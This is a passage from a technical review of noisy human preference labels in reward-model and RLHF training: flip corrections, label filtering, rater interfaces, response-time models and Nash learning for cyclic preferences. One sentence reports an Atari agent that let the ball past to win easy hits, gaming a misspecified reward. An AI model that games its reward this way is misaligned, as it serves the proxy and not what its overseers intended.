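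Their order argument assumes that raters are right at least half the time on every pair, and more often when the true gap is larger. Even random flips meet this condition. So does fatigue that only adds noise, if raters see pairs in random order. For these kinds of error, the argument gives good reason not to worry much about shrunken gaps, at least in best-of-N sampling.

A reward model can learn the wrong order when raters' errors depend on the answer. In the second example, A is further ahead of C than B is, but raters recognise A's lead less often, so the model wrongly ranks B above A. A systematic shift in preferences reverses the majority only on close pairs. A 3-point shift towards A turns a 51–49 preference for B into a 52–48 preference for A, but only narrows a 60–40 preference for B to 57–43. When preferences form a cycle, there is no correct order for the model to recover.

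Nishimori and colleagues extend the order argument to policy training. They prove that if a reward ranks all answers correctly, the ideal policy under the usual penalty has a higher true reward on average than the starting policy. When 10% of labels flip, the policy still improves, but by less. For example, with the penalty's weight τ at 0.5, a 90% preference for one answer over another multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 21 instead of 81.

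They also state that a broad class of loss functions, including the usual log loss, recovers the right order whenever majority choices match it. The second example contradicts this for the log loss, because most people prefer A to B and both to C, but the fitted reward ranks B first. The proof assumes that the reward gap for each pair can take any value, but the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

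The result does hold in this example for the sigmoid loss, which Nishimori and colleagues recommend for noisy labels. As the gaps between rewards grow, that loss approaches the share of labels that the ranking contradicts. Ranking A first, then B, then C contradicts 86 of the 300 labels, while putting B first contradicts at least 96. However, the sizes of the gaps no longer reflect how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Nishimori and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover errors whose rate varies from pair to pair. They expect such errors to be common because similar responses are harder to tell apart.

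Gap sizes also affect how fast the policy improves. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that policy training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model in place of human preferences. A reward with a perfect order but compressed gaps raised the true score more slowly than less accurate rewards, including some that ordered only about two-thirds of the policy's own responses correctly.

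The researchers had first put all the rewards on a common scale, so small numbers alone did not explain the problem. Random flips also compress gaps unevenly, but this experiment did not test flipped labels. The less accurate rewards had an advantage only in short training runs. With longer training, the true score levelled off sooner and could fall.

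## How much label error can training withstand?

Researchers test how well training tolerates label error by corrupting a known share of the labels, training on them, and scoring the resulting policy. This requires every comparison to have a right answer, so most of these experiments use software instead of human raters.

### Human mistakes in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran an early test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games, using recordings of an expert's play and up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most runs, software picked the clip that earned more points. In others, human contractors compared the clips and got 5% to 10% of the labels wrong.

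The team then added mistakes to the software's labels. Error rates of 5% to 10% had little effect in most games but clearly lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so many pairs contain no points in either clip. The labels on the remaining pairs carry most of the information, which is probably why mistakes do more harm in this game.

Random mistakes explained only part of the gap between human and software raters. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised deaths, although the game's score does not, and the program learned to play passively. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, so the program sometimes let the ball past to get an easy hit on the restart. These differences are systematic, so the loss function's allowance for 10% random answers cannot correct them.

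### The simulated raters of B-Pref

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around simulated raters with known flaws. The basic rater adds up the true reward in two clips of a simulated robot and always prefers the higher total. Each of the others changes one thing:

| Simulated rater | What changes |
|---|---|
| Random | Chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with β at 1 |
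| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, on any pair |
| Short-sighted | Counts a reward ten steps before the end 35% as much as one at the end |
| Skipping | Declines to compare two clips that both have low rewards |
| Undecided | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close |

The researchers tried two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well when every label was correct, but often did poorly with the random and mistaken raters. On the harder walking task, the skipping and undecided raters produced better results than the perfect rater.

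The random rater comes closest to modelling fatigue or cognitive load that makes choices noisier, with a lower β for a more tired or overloaded rater. The mistaken rater resembles someone whose attention lapses no matter how easy the pair is. The short-sighted rater could represent someone with an overloaded memory, although this fits video clips better than chatbot answers, because raters often skip the later parts of an answer.

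None of these raters changes during a session. The benchmark does not include a rater whose β falls from 1 to 0.35, as in the Dutch railway survey, though one would be easy to program. The mistaken rater's error rate is also the same for short and long clips. Every simulated rater gives each clip a single score, so none can have a cyclic preference.

### Adding noise to language-model training

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, varied the noise rate from 5% to 50%. They trained T5-Large (770 million parameters) with DPO on summaries and chat replies. They used a reward model with 11 billion parameters to determine the correct label for each pair and to measure how often the trained policy's outputs beat those of the starting policy.

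Each extra 10 percentage points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50%, but was slightly harmful when labels were completely random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 30-point loss as if it applied at any noise level, but it occurred only above 40% noise.

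The theory of random flips may explain why the curve steepens. *Provably Robust DPO* finds that if a fraction ε of labels are flipped, training needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to reach the same accuracy as with no flips. That is about 6 times as many with 30% flips, 25 times with 40% and 100 times with 45%.

Gao and colleagues estimate that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs used in practice are noisy. They count as noisy any label that differs from a reference, such as an expert's preference, so their estimate includes differences in taste. If label errors alone are rarer than that, most datasets lie on the flatter part of the curve.

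They also found that the kind of noise hardly mattered at a given error rate. Uniform label flips, Bradley-Terry randomness and random errors in the scores all did similar harm. None of these favours one kind of answer, so the finding doesn't extend to systematic shifts.

Newer experiments show a similar pattern. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) compared models trained with DPO on partly flipped labels against one trained on the original labels. The model with 10% of its labels flipped won 45.9% of comparisons, and the model with 30% flipped won 34.5%, where 50% would mean the flips did no harm. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset, and every method it tested got worse as the flip rate rose.

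Most of these experiments use models with 0.8 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. They also flip labels in datasets that already contain some errors, so the true error rate is higher than the stated one.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If developers know the flip rate, they can change the loss to cancel its effect on average. Let L(A over B) be the ordinary loss for a label that says A is better. The corrected loss in *Provably Robust DPO* is

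[(1 − ε)L(A over B) − εL(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε)

Training computes the ordinary loss for the recorded label and the loss for the opposite label. It subtracts a small fraction of the second loss from the first and rescales the result.

Suppose A is better, the current score gap is 2.2 and ε is 10%. The ordinary loss is 0.11 for the right label and 2.31 for the wrong one. The corrected loss is −0.17 for the right label and 2.58 for the wrong one. Since 90% of labels are right, the average corrected loss is 0.9 × (−0.17) + 0.1 × 2.58 = 0.11, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels.

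The correction increases the effect of every label, including the wrong ones. In ordinary training, a label has almost no effect once the model gives it a probability close to 1. With ε at 10%, the corrected loss adds 0.125 to the size of every label's gradient, so even a label the model already predicts keeps widening the gap between the two responses' scores. The correction works because right labels outnumber wrong ones. But when a pair has only one label, nothing in the loss stops the gap from growing.

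Label smoothing, a common alternative, adds the opposite label's loss instead of subtracting it. This discourages extreme scores, but it further shrinks score gaps that flipped labels have already narrowed. If everyone prefers A and 10% of labels flip, A receives 90% of the labels, and smoothing at the same rate lowers its fitted probability to 82%.

The largest gains in *Provably Robust DPO* came from an experiment with film reviews. GPT-2 Large completed reviews from their opening words, and a classifier scored how positive they were, from 0 to 1. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed and flipped 40% of the labels.

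| Labels and loss | Average score with DPO | Average score with a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flips, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flips, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flips, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

These conditions are nearly ideal for the correction, because the researchers flipped labels evenly and set the rate themselves. Nishimori and colleagues likewise used the true flip rate in the corrected loss when they tested it on a 3-billion-parameter model.

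The gains were smaller on Anthropic's dialogue data, where nobody knows the error rate. The researchers tried rates from 10% to 40%, and 10% gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. Those labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels, so this result does not measure how often raters were wrong. With Llama-2 7B, the corrected loss improved the win rate over the starting policy by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for label smoothing.

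### Filtering and reversing suspect labels

Another approach is to find the wrong labels and remove or reverse them. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) did this for simulated robots. It relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. If a partly trained reward model gives every correct label a probability of at least 90%, it gives every wrong label at most 10%, so a very low probability suggests the label is wrong.

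At each update, the method sorts the labels by the probability that the reward model gives them:

1. It trains on labels whose probability is above a cut-off. The cut-off is lenient at first and becomes stricter.
2. It reverses labels with a probability below 1 in 1,000 and trains on the reversed version.
3. It leaves out the labels in between.

The filter works badly if the first reward model is poor. Cheng and colleagues therefore train the reward model before any comparisons arrive, using a score for how unfamiliar the robot's situation is.

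They added RIME to PEBBLE, an existing algorithm for learning from preferences, and compared it with other remedies. With 30% of labels wrong, the robot arm completed two tasks at these rates:

| Method | Pressing a button | Hammering a nail |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE alone | 22% | 9% |
| With label smoothing | 28% | 4% |
| Dropping the labels with the highest loss | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 80% | 59% |

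The gains did not extend to a running task, where RIME did no better than PEBBLE on average across error rates from 10% to 30%. The hammering results varied widely between runs. RIME also needed many labels. With 30% errors, reducing the labels for the button task from 20,000 to 10,000 cut the success rate from 80% to 39%.

Cheng and colleagues also had five students with no knowledge of robotics compare clips of a simulated robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function written by experts. RIME still learned to do repeated backflips from 100 labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If the errors had been spread randomly across all pairs, those 100 labels would have carried about as much information as four error-free ones. The students therefore probably either made most of their mistakes on pairs where the choice mattered little or judged by a slightly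 different but still useful standard.

Gao and colleagues tested a simpler filter that drops close pairs, whatever their labels. It did not help when close and clear pairs were equally likely to have flipped labels. It helped when errors were more common on close pairs, even though the best setting removed over half the data. But the filter measured closeness with the same reward model that defined the right answers, a model that developers don't have in practice.

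More recent methods adjust how much each label counts. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reduces the influence of suspect pairs, but the size of the reduction may need tuning for each task. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates how likely each label is to be correct, reversed or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 5% to 30% of labels flipped, it did better than every method it was compared with.

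Luo and colleagues give each label a weight that starts at 1 and falls if the fitted model strongly contradicts the label. At one half the label has no effect, and at zero it counts as its opposite. With 10% to 30% of labels flipped, models trained this way won 53% to 55% of comparisons against a DPO model trained on the original, unflipped labels. Undoing the flips could not by itself explain this advantage. The method may also correct errors in the original data or benefit from the extra rounds of training.

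### When the error rate varies

Nearly all these tests give every label the same chance of being flipped. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, uses flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40%. Fatigue and cognitive load may not produce errors this evenly.

Fatigue is easier to handle, provided that raters see pairs in random order. If 5% of labels flip in the first half of a session and 25% in the second half, the corrected loss gives the right scores with ε set to the average, 15%. For close pairs, giving the later labels less weight would help only as much as collecting about 8% more labels.

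Errors caused by the cognitive load of long answers are harder to correct. Suppose people choose the better answer 90% of the time on both short and long pairs, but load then flips 20% of the labels on long pairs. If half the pairs are long, the average flip rate is 10%. With ε set to 10%, the corrected loss turns the 90% on short pairs into 100%, so the learned score gap grows without limit. On long pairs, the better answer gets 74% of the labels, which the correction raises only to 80%, for a learned gap of 1.4. The correct gap is 2.2 for both.

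Xu and colleagues address this by estimating a separate ε for each pair. Their formula uses how predictable the text is, how far apart the current model scores the two answers, and how long the answers are, which they treat as a source of cognitive load. A label has no effect on training if its estimated ε is 50%, and pushes training towards the answer the annotator rejected if the estimate is higher.

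As with the scale β, we cannot tell from the labels alone whether long pairs have more errors or just smaller differences in quality, so the estimate depends on the formula being right. Luo and colleagues note that this method's guarantee holds only if the formula is right.

### Shared biases

The formula that Xu and colleagues use also gives the same ε whichever answer the rater chose. It can therefore represent a rater who makes more mistakes on long pairs, but not one who leans towards the longer answer. The corrected loss has a similar weakness and can enlarge a shift in the labels. If strain moves the labels on an evenly split pair from 50% to 53%, a correction for 10% flips treats the extra 3 points as a real preference weakened by the flips and raises them to 3.75.

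Filters can fail more seriously when many raters make the same error. If most raters under load choose the longer answer, the first reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The filter then treats the labels of raters who chose a better short answer as errors, and removes or reverses them. Luo and colleagues prove that their method finds the flipped labels, but the proof assumes that the initial fit already points in the right direction.

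*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) comes closest to testing a systematic shift in labels. It compared random label flips with flips based on response length, which favoured shorter answers. Its method ranked test pairs more accurately than other robust methods under both kinds of error. This is encouraging, but the test used only one artificial bias and measured the accuracy of the learned reward, not the quality of the policy's answers.

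### Suspect labels and minority views

Filters also have trouble telling an error from an unusual preference. Suppose 10% of labels flip at random and we know exactly what share of people prefer A. We can then calculate how many of the labels for B are errors:

| People who prefer A | Labels for B | Share of those labels that are errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 14% |
| 80% | 26% | 31% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |
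| 99% | 11% | 92% |

Reversing a label for B is therefore likely to be correct only when almost everybody prefers A. When 60% prefer A, 86% of the labels for B come from people who do prefer B. Luo and colleagues prove that no method can reliably detect whether a single label on a close pair has flipped, even given the true scores.

If 80% of annotators prefer response A and 20% prefer B, a filter that removes every label for B would make the preference for A look unanimous. Dropping the whole pair avoids this, but then neither group influences the choice between A and B. Questions that divide people are more likely to produce close pairs, so a filter like the one Gao and colleagues tested would remove those pairs first.

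Their experiment could not detect this cost because a single reward model defined the right answer to every question. To detect it, researchers would need to have people who hold the minority view judge policies trained with and without the filter, and calculate a separate win rate for that group.

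## What changes to the collection of comparisons reduce noise?

Developers who correct labels after collection have to guess which ones are wrong. They can also change how they collect comparisons so that raters make fewer mistakes or each label carries more information. Experiments support some of the usual advice, and some is based on statistical reasoning or custom.

### Order, repeats and breaks

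Randomising the order of the pairs, and of the answers within each pair, stops position bias and drift from always favouring the same answers, though it does not make annotators more accurate. This follows from the design, so it does not need an experiment to confirm it.

Raters may find a planned order easier, though. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for comparing videos of a robot arm that picks up a can and puts it in a bin. In a preliminary study, 12 people compared 36 pairs each, and several struggled to settle on criteria because they did not know how much the videos could vary. The system therefore starts with a wide range of videos and leaves similar pairs for later. This makes late pairs harder than early ones, so extra noise in late answers could come from either fatigue or difficulty. A few varied practice pairs followed by random order would avoid this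 problem.

Repeated pairs measure noise, but only roughly for any one rater. FARPLS repeats one pair after about every ten new ones. If a rater's true test-retest consistency is 80%, an estimate from ten repeats has a standard error of 13 percentage points. With 30 repeats, the number per expert in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the standard error falls to 7 points. A few repeats per rater are therefore more useful for monitoring a whole group than for deciding which raters to dismiss.

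The advice to take breaks and limit sessions is based mostly on custom. FARPLS suggests a rest whenever a rater contradicts an earlier answer, but its evaluation did not test this feature separately. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (Henley and Piorkowski, 2024) reports in its conclusion that people showed signs of fatigue after an hour, but it gives no data for this, and its participants labelled for only two 25-minute periods. All of them completed more labels in the second period than in the first, which suggests learning.

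Software could also assign work to the least tired raters. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, found fewer errors when a program considered mood and fatigue when choosing who labelled each item. But the raters were simulated, with fatigue set to lower their performance by 2% or 4%, so the result can't show how much this would reduce errors among real raters.

### Letting raters call a tie

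Letting raters record ties reduces noise. A rater who finds two answers equally good but must choose one can only pick at random. When each pair gets one label, the reward model learns from that random pick as if it were a preference. Counting a tie as half a win for each answer gives the same result on average without the random error.

Ties also carry information about the score gap. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* uses the Davidson model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model so that

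P(tie) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

where d is the score gap and ν measures how readily raters call ties. With ν at 1, raters call a tie 33% of the time when the answers are equal and 23% of the time when the gap is 2.2. When they do choose, the odds are the same as in the Bradley-Terry model.

Annotators who are allowed to call ties may use them to avoid hard comparisons. Some of the painting experts never called a tie, while another did so in 25.7% of comparisons, and experts who called more ties tended to agree less with the consensus. But a less certain expert would both call more ties and agree less, so this doesn't show that the option made their labels worse.

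Raters need a "cannot tell" button separate from the one for ties. A tie is evidence that two scores are close, whereas a rater who can't follow a legal argument has given no evidence about either answer. Christiano and colleagues offered raters both options.

### Three interface studies

Henley and Piorkowski tested a tool called CAL, which shows the labelling guidelines on screen, blocks invalid labels and can lead a rater to a label through yes-or-no questions. Ten employees of a technology company labelled chatbot conversations with CAL and with a spreadsheet. All of them reported the same or less mental load with CAL, and the number of labels they completed differed by less than 2% between the two. The study did not measure accuracy or consistency, so it does not show whether the lower load reduced noise.

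The FARPLS study measured consistency. FARPLS marks key moments in each video, such as collisions, and charts the feature on which each video is most unusual. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 42 people to FARPLS or a plain interface, and each person judged 105 pairs of videos plus ten repeats.

| Result | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% |
| Average labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
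| Reported mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Reported boredom (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |
| Confidence in own labels (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |

The differences in effort and confidence could be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. If all the changed answers came from random error, the error rate fell from about 12% to 6%.

This is the best evidence here that an interface can reduce noise, but it has two weaknesses. People who spent longer on each pair may have remembered their first answers better. The charts may also have steered raters towards whichever feature was unusual, which would make their answers consistent but not necessarily right, and the task had no correct answers to check them against.

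A new interface can also lower agreement, at least at first. In Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, six trained raters switched from a form they had used for six months to one that was easier to read and let them highlight matching words. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46, then recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items. The layout may not have caused the drop, because the task also changed from picking the best of five summaries to ranking the best few.

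All six raters said that highlighting was useful, but one never highlighted a word and another highlighted 509. Gooding and colleagues suspect that raters praise a new tool to please their employer. Reports of lower mental load may be unreliable for the same reason.

### Comparing pairs or rating one at a time

The painting experts each rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5, rested for two days, and then compared 612 pairs of them. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. Each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per expert but received only one rating on each quality. The researchers report that agreement was still higher for the comparisons when they equalised the number of judgements. However, the experts always rated first, so they knew the paintings better when they compared them.

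Comparisons also took far longer than ratings, about 108 hours in total against 7. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.86 with those from the full panel's comparisons. Three experts' ratings took about 1.4 hours altogether, and the correlation with the rankings from the full panel's ratings was 0.91. The two correlations aren't fully comparable because they use different panel rankings, but they suggest that ratings from several people can be a better use of experts' time than comparisons from one.

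Long text widens the gap in effort between rating and comparing, because comparing requires more reading. Rating nine responses takes nine readings, while comparing all 36 pairs separately takes up to 72. Ratings also place items on a fixed scale, which comparisons can't do. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* therefore took the order mainly from comparisons and the scale from paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on.

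Putting two responses side by side may also draw attention to superficial differences. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with language models as judges. They rewrote the response that a judge had liked less, making it more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judges' preference flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared the two responses directly, but in only 9% when they scored each one separately. The judges were open-weight models from 2024, and people may behave differently.

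### Asking for more than a choice

Raters could also explain their choices. In Karalus (2024), *Tell me why*, a rater who compares two clips of a simulated robot also marks the moments that mattered. Training then penalises the reward model if its scores depend on other moments. This sped up learning in tests with 700 comparisons, but the rater was a program, so the tests did not measure how much effort the marking takes a person. If marking doubles the time per comparison, a developer gets half as many comparisons from the same rater time, and the marks have to make up for the difference.

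Asking raters how strong their preference is takes less work. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on MultiPref with added information about the strength of each preference. Raters' statements that an answer was slightly or clearly better raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Agreement among the four raters of each pair raised it by 3.0 points. Agreement was therefore the better guide to strength in this dataset, but it requires several labels per pair.

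### How response time reveals preference strength

Response time would give information about the strength of a preference without an extra question. Most methods that use it rely on the drift diffusion model from psychology. The model assumes a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches one of two boundaries, at +a for option A and −a for option B. The total changes at an average rate v, which represents the strength of the preference for A. A more cautious person has a higher a and needs more evidence before choosing.

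*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) sets out what follows. The probability of choosing A is σ(2av), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the boundary setting the scale. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(av) and the average decision time is (a/v)tanh(av). Dividing one by the other leaves

average choice / average decision time = v/a

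which is the preference strength relative to the boundary height. With a at 1, the model gives these values:

| Preference strength v | Chance of choosing A | Average choice | Decision time, relative to a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 90% | 0.80 | 73% |
| 2.3 | 99% | 0.98 | 43% |
| 4.6 | 99.99% | 1.00 | 22% |

The preference doubles in strength between the last two rows, but the choices barely change, so detecting the difference from choices would take hundreds of labels. The decision time halves, which is much easier to detect.

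In principle, response times could also separate two kinds of strain that have the same effect on the labels. Suppose a rater starts in the second row and drops to choosing A 75% of the time. If the pairs have become harder to judge and v has halved, decisions take about 25% longer. If the rater has become careless and a has halved, decisions take about 70% less time. But a method that assumes a fixed boundary would mistake the careless rater's haste for a stronger preference, because v/a doubles when a halves.

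### Tests of response-time methods

The 2024 bandit study used the ratio to speed up a search for a person's favourite option. A bandit algorithm chooses which pairs to show and must identify the best option within a time limit. The researchers fitted the diffusion model to people in three existing datasets and simulated their answers. The algorithm made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices, mainly because it learned more from strong preferences. The simulated people followed the diffusion model exactly, which favours the method.

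*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses response times in reward learning. It proves that for linear reward models, error grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences under the usual log loss, but only linearly under a loss that includes response times. Small mistakes in the estimated times have little effect on the learned reward. The method was tested on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

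Response times could also help when raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A with a strength of 1 and 40% prefer B with a strength of 2. In a drift-diffusion model, where each rater accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold (here, a = 1), about 54% of labels favour A, but the average preference favours B. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices and response times together can recover this average, even if each rater is anonymous and answers only once.

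The method was tested on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Its match with the average of the individual preferences was about 0.998, where 1 is perfect, compared with at most 0.994 for choices alone. The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, so if some people are simply quicker to decide, it counts their preferences as stronger.

### The problem of reading time

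All these formulas use the time a person spends deciding, but measured times also include reading. The bandit study treats reading time as a known constant and subtracts it. In its simulations, using the raw times made little difference.

Reading time is a much bigger problem with chatbot answers, because it is long and varies from pair to pair. For the answers in PreferRead, reading everything once at the raters' usual pace would take nearly two minutes. If the decision itself takes five seconds, a 10% error in the estimated reading time is more than twice the decision time. People also skip passages, reread others and form opinions as they read, so there may be no clear point at which reading ends and deciding begins.

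Kaufmann and colleagues used response time as a signal of preference strength, comparing times only within the same rater and between texts of similar length to reduce the effects of rater speed and text length. In simulations with varied rater speeds, their method needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary training. But on MultiPref, the only test here with real comparisons of language-model responses, response time was not a useful signal. One possible reason is that the recorded time included other parts of the form, which also asked for the strength of the preference, ratings by category and written reasons. Recording the choice before asking the other questions would give a fairer test.

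### More labels or more careful labels?

On a fixed budget, more time per label means fewer labels. If random error is the only problem, the value of a label on a close pair is proportional to (1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate, as it is with flipped labels. A slower method is worthwhile if it raises this value by a larger factor than it raises the time per label.

By this measure, each FARPLS label carried about 34% more information but took 39% longer, so an hour of labelling produced about the same amount of information with either interface. The 10-point gain in consistency has a margin of error of about 9 points, so either interface could in fact produce more per hour.

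Reducing errors helps more when labels are noisier. Halving an error rate of 20% makes each label worth 78% more, while halving a rate of 10% adds only 27%. Projects can also choose between labelling new pairs and relabelling old ones. Gooding and colleagues note that OpenAI's summarisation project mostly collected one label per item to get through more material, although taking the most common of three labels raised agreement. Collecting single labels is reasonable when errors are random, because a new pair also trains the reward model on new text.

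Hurried raters may all make the same mistake, such as missing an error in the last paragraph. In that case, paying fewer people to read to the end could help more than collecting extra labels, even if the raters' test-retest consistency stayed the same.

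## What can replace a single reward score when preferences cycle?

If most people really do prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores will fit their labels, and more careful labelling won't remove the cycle. The alternative is to learn the comparisons themselves. A preference model takes a prompt and two responses and estimates P(A over B), the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer A. Its estimates for different pairs don't have to fit a ranking.

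*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* builds such a model by starting with a language model that can already pick the better of two answers and training it further on preference labels with the usual log loss. With enough labels, the model's estimate of how often raters prefer A to B does not depend on which other pairs they saw. The paper proves that a reward model lacks this property whenever the Bradley-Terry model fits imperfectly. This is why, in an earlier example, adding a poor third answer could reverse the reward model's ranking of two good ones.

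Without scores, however, training has nothing to maximise, so it needs a different goal.

### A policy that no other policy beats

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* treats training as a game between two policies. Each gives a response to the same prompt, and P(π over π′) is the average probability that people prefer the response from π to the one from π′. The goal is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

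max over π of [min over π′ of P(π over π′)]

A policy scores 50% against a copy of itself, so its worst result can't be above 50%. A theorem of game theory guarantees that some policy has a worst result of 50%, so no opponent beats it more than half the time. When both players use this policy, neither can gain by switching, so the game is at a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 90% of the time. A policy that always gives A loses 90% of the time to one that always gives C. A policy that gives each response a third of the time avoids this. An opponent that always gives A wins 50% of the time against A, 90% against B and 10% against C, which averages 50%. An opponent that always gives B, always gives C, or mixes the three also wins 50% of the time.

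As before, RLHF leaves the relative probabilities of these three responses unchanged. If the policy began by giving A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, it would keep those proportions, and an opponent that always gave C would beat it 70% of the time.

In an uneven three-way cycle, each response's share is proportional to the majority's lead in the comparison that leaves it out. Take the earlier group in which 40% of raters rank the answers A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B. Majorities of 70%, 70% and 60% form the cycle:

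| Response | Raters who rank it first | Average win rate against the other two | Share in the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 45% | 40% |

A reward model would rank C last, but the Nash solution gives C the same probability as A, because C is the only response that beats A. These probabilities also don't match the share of people who like each response best.

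### How training finds the equilibrium

A policy that learns only to beat its latest version can cycle from A to C to B and back to A. Some game-playing algorithms avoid this by averaging all past versions, but storing many copies of a large language model takes a lot of storage space.

The paper's algorithm, Nash-MD, uses a blend of the current policy and the starting policy as the opponent. Each step makes this change:

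π_next(y) ∝ π_blend(y) · exp(η · P(y over π_blend))

where η is the step size. Responses that tend to beat the blend become more likely. For policies that store a separate probability for every response, the paper proves that the latest version approaches the equilibrium at a rate of about 1/T after T steps. The proof includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which also makes the equilibrium unique. The penalty pulls the solution towards the starting policy, so an even cycle gives exactly a third each only if there is no penalty or the policy started with equal shares.

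The paper tested 12 versions of Nash learning on summarising Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The judge preferred the best version's summaries to those from ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time, but preferred RLHF to seven of the other versions. The paper does not claim that Nash learning is superior, because the two approaches relied on different learned models, whose quality may have differed.

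Even if Nash learning clearly beat RLHF, that would not show that cycles mattered, because the two methods weight the same improvement differently. Raising a response's chance of winning from 90% to 99% adds 2.4 to its score gap, which RLHF uses, but only nine percentage points to its win rate, which Nash learning uses. The paper gives an example in which the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, so there are no cycles, but the two methods still favour different policies because a constraint rules out always giving the best response.

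### A vector for each response

A preference model that reads two responses together has to run once for every pair, which is 36 times for nine responses. Its answer can also change with the order of the two. The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* avoids both problems by processing each response once and giving it a vector, which is a short list of numbers. In the simplest version, A has the numbers a₁ and a₂, B has b₁ and b₂, and the comparison score is

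s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

The logistic function turns this score into a probability. Swapping A and B only reverses the score's sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the order of the responses makes no difference. If the second number is always 1, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

Vectors of two numbers can represent a cycle. Each response's vector is an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a circle, and the score for A against B is the sine of the angle from A's arrow to B's. If the arrows for A, B and C are 120° apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of 0.87. The model also learns a multiplier for each prompt, and a multiplier of about 2.5 turns a score of 0.87 into a 90% preference. Vectors with more numbers add several such terms together, and with enough numbers per response, they can reproduce any set of pairwise probabilities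 between 0 and 1.

On four sets of cyclic preferences, the general preference model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted 50% to 63%. This confirms that the general preference model can represent cycles, but no model that gives each response a single score could have done well on this test. Any ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at least one of the three comparisons wrong, which limits accuracy to 67%.

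The researchers built these cyclic preferences by switching criteria in UltraFeedback, where a language model had supplied the ratings, so no person expressed them. The paper also gives an example meant to show a cycle without a change of criteria, in which three responses describe an arts centre in Mississippi. But the researchers infer what "some evaluators" and "others" would prefer instead of recording anyone's choices. The third response also has the highest total rating, so a single score could rank the three.

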